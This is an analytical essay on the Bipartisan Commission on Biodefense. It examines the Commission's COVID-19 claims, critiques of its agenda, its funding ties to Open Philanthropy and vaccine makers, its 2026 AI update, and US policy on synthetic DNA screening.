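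The Commission has grown more confident on this point. In 2021 it wrote that the country would have been much better prepared if it had followed the 2015 recommendations. It wrote in the preface to the *National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) that with prompt action COVID-19 "would not have taken such a deadly toll". Asha George (2023), then its executive director, told a House subcommittee that the pandemic had proven the Commission correct. The pandemic confirmed the warning that the country was vulnerable, but it did not test the remedies, because the government had not carried out most of them.

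Some of the proposals would probably have helped against COVID-19. The United States had faulty test kits and too few masks when the virus arrived, and the Blueprint had called for rapid diagnostic tests, better hospital preparation and stronger medical supplies. But its schedule ran to late 2020, so even if the government had kept to it, the slower items might still have been unfinished.

Other harm came from political choices. No recommendation could have made leaders give consistent advice about masks, or made people trust it. A 2022 study of 165 European regions, cited by the Hoover Institution, found that regions where government supporters and opponents differed most in political trust had more excess deaths in the first wave.

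Evidence is mixed on whether countries with higher preparedness scores fared better in the Covid-19 pandemic. The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first among 195 countries in 2019, a few months before the pandemic began. The United States went on to have one of the worst death tolls among rich nations. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or death rates. They did find fewer infections in countries where people had more trust in the government and each other. A year later, in *BMJ Global Health*, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for undercounted deaths and the age of each population, and found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths.

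Preparedness therefore seems to help, but a country can waste it. The Commission's claim is plausible if it means that fewer Americans would have died, though nobody has shown that the difference would have been large.

### Is the threat overstated, or the agenda too broad?

Mauroni also objects to treating all biological dangers as one problem. He divides the field into five areas: preventing natural disease, responding to bioterrorism, protecting troops, keeping laboratories safe, and protecting farms and food. Different agencies and committees handle each area, and he argues that mixing them wastes money. He was criticizing CSIS, but the Commission uses the same broad definition. He considers deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents very small threats compared with natural outbreaks.

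The history of terrorism supports his view of attacks. According to a summary by Graham and colleagues, Derrick Tin and colleagues counted 33 biological attacks by terrorists from 1970 to 2019 that killed 9 people in total. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus think fears of a biological arms race between states are overstated, because biological weapons remain difficult to test and deliver even with new technology.

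However, the small death toll so far is weak evidence about the risk of a rare attack with a contagious pathogen, and Cross and Carus still want defenses against a few capable states. In 2025, Mauroni and Cross argued that biological weapons from one of those states, China, could be more useful in war than Cold War designs, although public sources do not prove that China has an active program.

The Commission justifies its broad approach by arguing that many defenses work whatever the source of an outbreak. Hospitals need isolation rooms and vaccine factories need spare capacity whether an outbreak is natural or not, and doctors may not know at first which it is. Mauroni partly agrees, saying that medical response and recovery have much in common across threats. There is less overlap in prevention, where guarding a laboratory's freezers has little to do with vaccinating cattle.

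The financial case for Apollo depends mostly on natural pandemics, so it would hold even if the Commission has exaggerated the danger of attack. Vaccines, tests and cleaner indoor air would still be worth paying for, but tools for identifying an attacker and a replacement for BioWatch would be much harder to justify.

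## How does it stand among biosecurity experts and in the AI debate?

The Commission drew attention in government early. In June 2016, eight months after the first Blueprint, CIA director John Brennan cited its work in remarks at the Council on Foreign Relations. Open Philanthropy gave Brennan's citation and several mentions in congressional hearings as a reason for renewing the Commission's grant. Congressional committees were still inviting the Commission's leaders to testify in 2025.

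Officials evidently think the Commission is worth listening to, but they often decline its advice, as Dan Coats did when he refused to appoint an intelligence manager for biological threats.

### Members in government

Several people have moved between the Commission and senior government posts. Robert Kadlec, who directed the Commission's staff, left in 2015 to become deputy staff director of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and ran the health department's preparedness office from 2017 to 2021. Two commissioners joined the Biden administration, Lisa Monaco as deputy attorney general and Kenneth Wainstein as head of intelligence at the Department of Homeland Security. Gerald Parker, an ex officio member, led the White House's biosecurity work for part of 2025 under President Trump. Raj Panjabi joined the Commission from Biden's National Security Council.

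Presidents of both parties have trusted people from the Commission with important jobs. But Monaco and Wainstein had each been a president's homeland security adviser before joining it, so they had little need of its help to be noticed. The appointments also did little to advance the Commission's main proposals. Kadlec was at the health department when the 2018 strategy put that department's secretary in charge, the kind of arrangement the Commission had warned against. Parker's time at the White House did not stop the administration from cutting its biosecurity staff.

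### Other institutes

The Commission now competes for attention with other groups of former officials. Friedrichs said the CSIS working group drew on "numerous preexisting biodefense reviews", which is too general to show how much it took from any one of them. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers many of the same subjects as the Commission, including disease detection, attribution and emergency response. It also discusses general-purpose AI models, biological data and specialized biological AI tools separately. Sherwood-Randall was Biden's homeland security adviser, and the contributors include Beth Cameron, who ran the NSC's biodefense directorate, and Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House response to COVID-19.

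Sam Weiss Evans's *Transforming American Biosecurity* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) sets out requirements for a new federal biosecurity agency. It builds on the work of a different commission, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, whose 11 members included 4 sitting members of Congress. In 2025 that commission concluded unanimously that the United States needs a single, dedicated institution for biosecurity. A Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require the White House to study such a consolidation and plan for it.

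The Bipartisan Commission wants the National Security Advisor to coordinate the existing agencies, while Evans proposes a new agency, arguing that the existing ones were built for older threats and that "piecemeal fixes" only look like progress. A new agency would have its own staff and a clear duty to act, which the Commission's model doesn't guarantee. But it would take years to build and would still need the White House to settle disputes with the Pentagon and the health department.

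### Who pays for the Commission?

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has recommended about $18.8 million in grants to the Commission.

| Year of award | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $300,000 |
| 2016, with a 2017 top-up | $1,800,000 |
| 2018 | $2,588,162 |
| 2020 | $2,970,000 |
| 2021 | $1,350,000 |
| 2022 | $5,200,000 |
| 2025 | $4,600,000 |
| **Total** | **$18,808,162** |

The 2016 figure includes $500,000 from a supplementary grant, which Open Philanthropy announced in *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense* (2017). Open Philanthropy's grant page *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense* lists the four most recent amounts. Open Philanthropy described the 2018 award, like most of the others, as general support, so the Commission did not have to spend the money on a particular project.

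The Commission has depended heavily on this donor from the beginning. Ridge called the support "absolutely critical" to the Commission's work with the administration and Congress, HSToday reported. By February 2015 the panel had raised only about $125,000 toward a budget of about $570,000, and it had postponed its third meeting for lack of money. About a third of that budget was for honoraria, at roughly $8,000 to $10,000 per person per event.

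The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense got all of its early money from the biodefense industry, according to Open Philanthropy. One of its original members, James Greenwood, was then running the Biotechnology Industry Organization, the biotech industry's main trade association. That organization has also been a donor. The Commission lists Bavarian Nordic, which makes a smallpox vaccine, as a current donor alongside Open Philanthropy. Its past donors include Emergent, which makes anthrax vaccines, and SIGA, which makes a smallpox drug. The federal government is a major customer of all three companies. The list gives no amounts or dates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the Commission's budget has come from industry.

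An obvious objection to the Commission is that it takes money from companies that would profit from its advice. Its 2024 Blueprint asked Congress to fund medical countermeasures at no less than the authorized level and to restore multiyear funding for buying them. It also called for regular reviews of how much smallpox medicine the country should stockpile. The request most open to this objection was to end OMB's review of purchases under Project BioShield. Ending the review might speed up contracts, but it would also remove a check on what the government buys from companies like the Commission's donors.

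None of this proves that donors shaped the recommendations. Groups with other funding, such as the CSIS working group, have also called for more spending on countermeasures. The Commission has attacked at least one established federal program, BioWatch, and it publishes its donors' names. Still, its advice on buying vaccines and drugs deserves less weight than the same advice from someone with no such ties, especially where the advice would loosen oversight.

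Open Philanthropy poses a different problem, because it sells nothing to the government but has strong views on what matters. In 2015 it guessed that the panel was more worried than Open Philanthropy was about agents such as anthrax, which do not spread from person to person, and less worried about pandemics. It funded the panel anyway, which counts against the idea that it dictates the Commission's agenda. But the two are close. In the 2024 Blueprint, the Commission thanked Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had investigated the 2020 grants for Open Philanthropy, for his "assistance and support".

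The donor also funds much of the surrounding field. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) records a grant of $16 million over three years to that center. Its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists a $3.4 million grant for a project at SecureBio, whose co-founder Kevin Esvelt spoke at the Commission's 2026 meeting on AI. Experts from these groups may all be right when they agree with the Commission, but their agreement is less independent than the number of institutions suggests.

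### The Commission's work on AI

Biosecurity experts worry about two kinds of AI system. A novice might use large language models, which power chatbots, to get advice that once required an expert. Biological design tools are models trained on biological data that can generate designs for new proteins or predict how a genetic change will affect an organism. Scientists use these tools mainly for ordinary research, such as designing drugs.

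John O'Brien, a researcher on the Commission's staff, and Cassidy Nelson published *Assessing the Risks Posed by the Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. One of the 36 recommendations in the Commission's 2024 Blueprint concerned AI. The Commission asked Congress to amend a law so that an existing interagency committee on AI would identify these risks, assess them every year, and write a strategy for reducing them. The strategy would consider rules on the use of dangerous biological research in AI models.

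That recommendation had a clear legal route, but the evidence behind it was thin. The Commission wrote that openly available language models could already help develop biological weapons. Its example was an AI model for drug development that had produced designs for chemical weapons. The example was a real warning about misuse, but it involved neither a language model nor a pathogen.

On June 4, 2026, the Commission held *Pandora's prompt*, its public meeting on AI. The Atlantic Council announced 11 speakers besides the co-chairs. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic were to discuss their safety tests and safeguards, and a Microsoft policy director was to discuss computing infrastructure. The others included researchers from the RAND Corporation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Federation of American Scientists. The announced program included no serving federal official, although sharing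 information between companies and government was one of the Commission's main concerns.

### The July 2026 update

A month later the Commission made AI the sixteenth priority of the Apollo Program and published Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) to announce it. The four-page update itself, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls for six investments:

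- AI systems that watch for outbreaks in people, animals, plants and the environment
- AI help with diagnosis, drug and vaccine discovery, and response planning
- forensic tools that trace where a pathogen came from
- marks that would let investigators recognize AI-generated genetic sequences
- secure facilities for testing AI models before their release
- better screening of DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and benchtop machines that make DNA

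The list is sensible, and half of it is about using AI for defense. The Commission also recognizes that company safeguards can't cover models that anyone can download and modify. But it gives no budget, deadline or draft law, and it doesn't assign any of the six investments to a particular agency. The 2024 recommendation on AI was more specific about who should act and which law Congress should change.

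The evidence is uneven as well. The central claim concerns "uplift", which the Commission defines as the increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm with an AI system's help. According to the Commission, controlled trials comparing people who do the same task with and without AI have found that those with modest scientific training write much stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they can use a leading model. It cites no source for this. A better plan also doesn't mean that the person could carry it out, since laboratory work takes skills that a written plan doesn't test. The Commission adds that "that gap closed" within months as models improved. This could mean that the AI advantage had disappeared, which is presumably the opposite of what the Commission meant.

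The Commission has better support for its claim about DNA screening. It cites a 2025 paper in *Science* by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*, which found that screening software could not reliably detect some proteins redesigned with AI. But Wittmann's team also developed and deployed fixes that greatly improved detection. The Commission doesn't mention these fixes, so it makes screening look weaker than the paper does.

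Other citations support less than they seem to. The Commission claims that specialized models work faster and more cheaply than any earlier method, citing two OpenAI announcements about the company's own biology model. It cites OpenAI again on information sharing. No AI company appears on the Commission's donor list, so there is no sign that OpenAI paid for this attention, but the Commission still relied on a company's account of its own product. Its source for the call for repeatable uplift trials is a virology quiz for AI models, which tests a model's knowledge rather than how much it helps a person.

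The Commission had stronger grounds for writing that no mandatory federal framework makes AI developers evaluate biological risk before releasing a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The main federal biosecurity measures since then deal with other parts of the problem. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk biological research that calls for monitoring the dangers of AI (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026), and its November policy regulates purchases of synthetic DNA. The Commission's statement was therefore still true in early December 2026, though some states have passed their own rules for AI developers. However, the Commission asked for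 investment in testing facilities rather than a law requiring developers to use them.

### Did the Commission shape the rules on synthetic DNA?

Companies make DNA to order from a sequence a customer sends. Screening means checking both the sequence and the customer before filling the order. Screening matters in the AI debate because a dangerous design on a computer can't infect anyone until someone turns it into physical material.

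The federal government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, four years before the Commission existed, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Biden's 2023 order on AI told officials to make screening a condition of federal research funding. The Commission asked for much the same thing in its 2024 Blueprint, published on April 17. It wanted federal grantees to buy only from suppliers that met a government screening standard, and officials to keep a list of verified suppliers. Twelve days later the White House published OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which set the funding condition. Biden's order had already required that condition, so the Blueprint cannot have been its cause.

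In May 2025 Trump ordered the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office, to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking whether a new version existed. The White House issued one on November 5, 2026, 15 months late.

In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI's Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan explained that the new policy is stricter. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA machines from certified suppliers or risk losing their funding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers.

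Biosecurity experts welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Esvelt of MIT thought some of the wording was too vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said that screening was only one of many tools and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Her view is close to the Commission's long-standing argument for preparing for every kind of outbreak.

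The November policy shares several features with the Commission's 2024 proposal, including certified suppliers, a condition on federal grants and a review at least every four years. The four-year review is the most specific match, but four years is a common interval in federal planning. The other shared features were already in the 2024 framework or follow naturally from it. The Commission may have helped keep officials aware of the idea, but the public record doesn't show that it changed the policy.

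Other groups were more prominent than the Commission in the campaign for a law. On the evening of June 3, 2026, hours before the Commission's meeting on AI, researchers, technologists and former White House officials published a letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it. The Commission cited the letter in an endnote to its July update but did not repeat the call for a mandate. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organization, had adopted targets that outsiders can check. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) states that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

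Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributed the political momentum for screening to national security concerns in both parties, support from the DNA industry, and biosecurity incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, named four policy agendas that included screening, among them the emerging biotechnology commission's final report and the White House's AI Action Plan, but not the Bipartisan Commission's Blueprint.

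The Commission joined an AI debate that laboratories, evaluators and other institutes were already leading. Its staff had seen the danger early, but others wrote the tests, the technical standards and the most detailed plans. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were still pending in November. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law covering every supplier, including those that sell only to private buyers, which is more than the Commission asked for in 2024.
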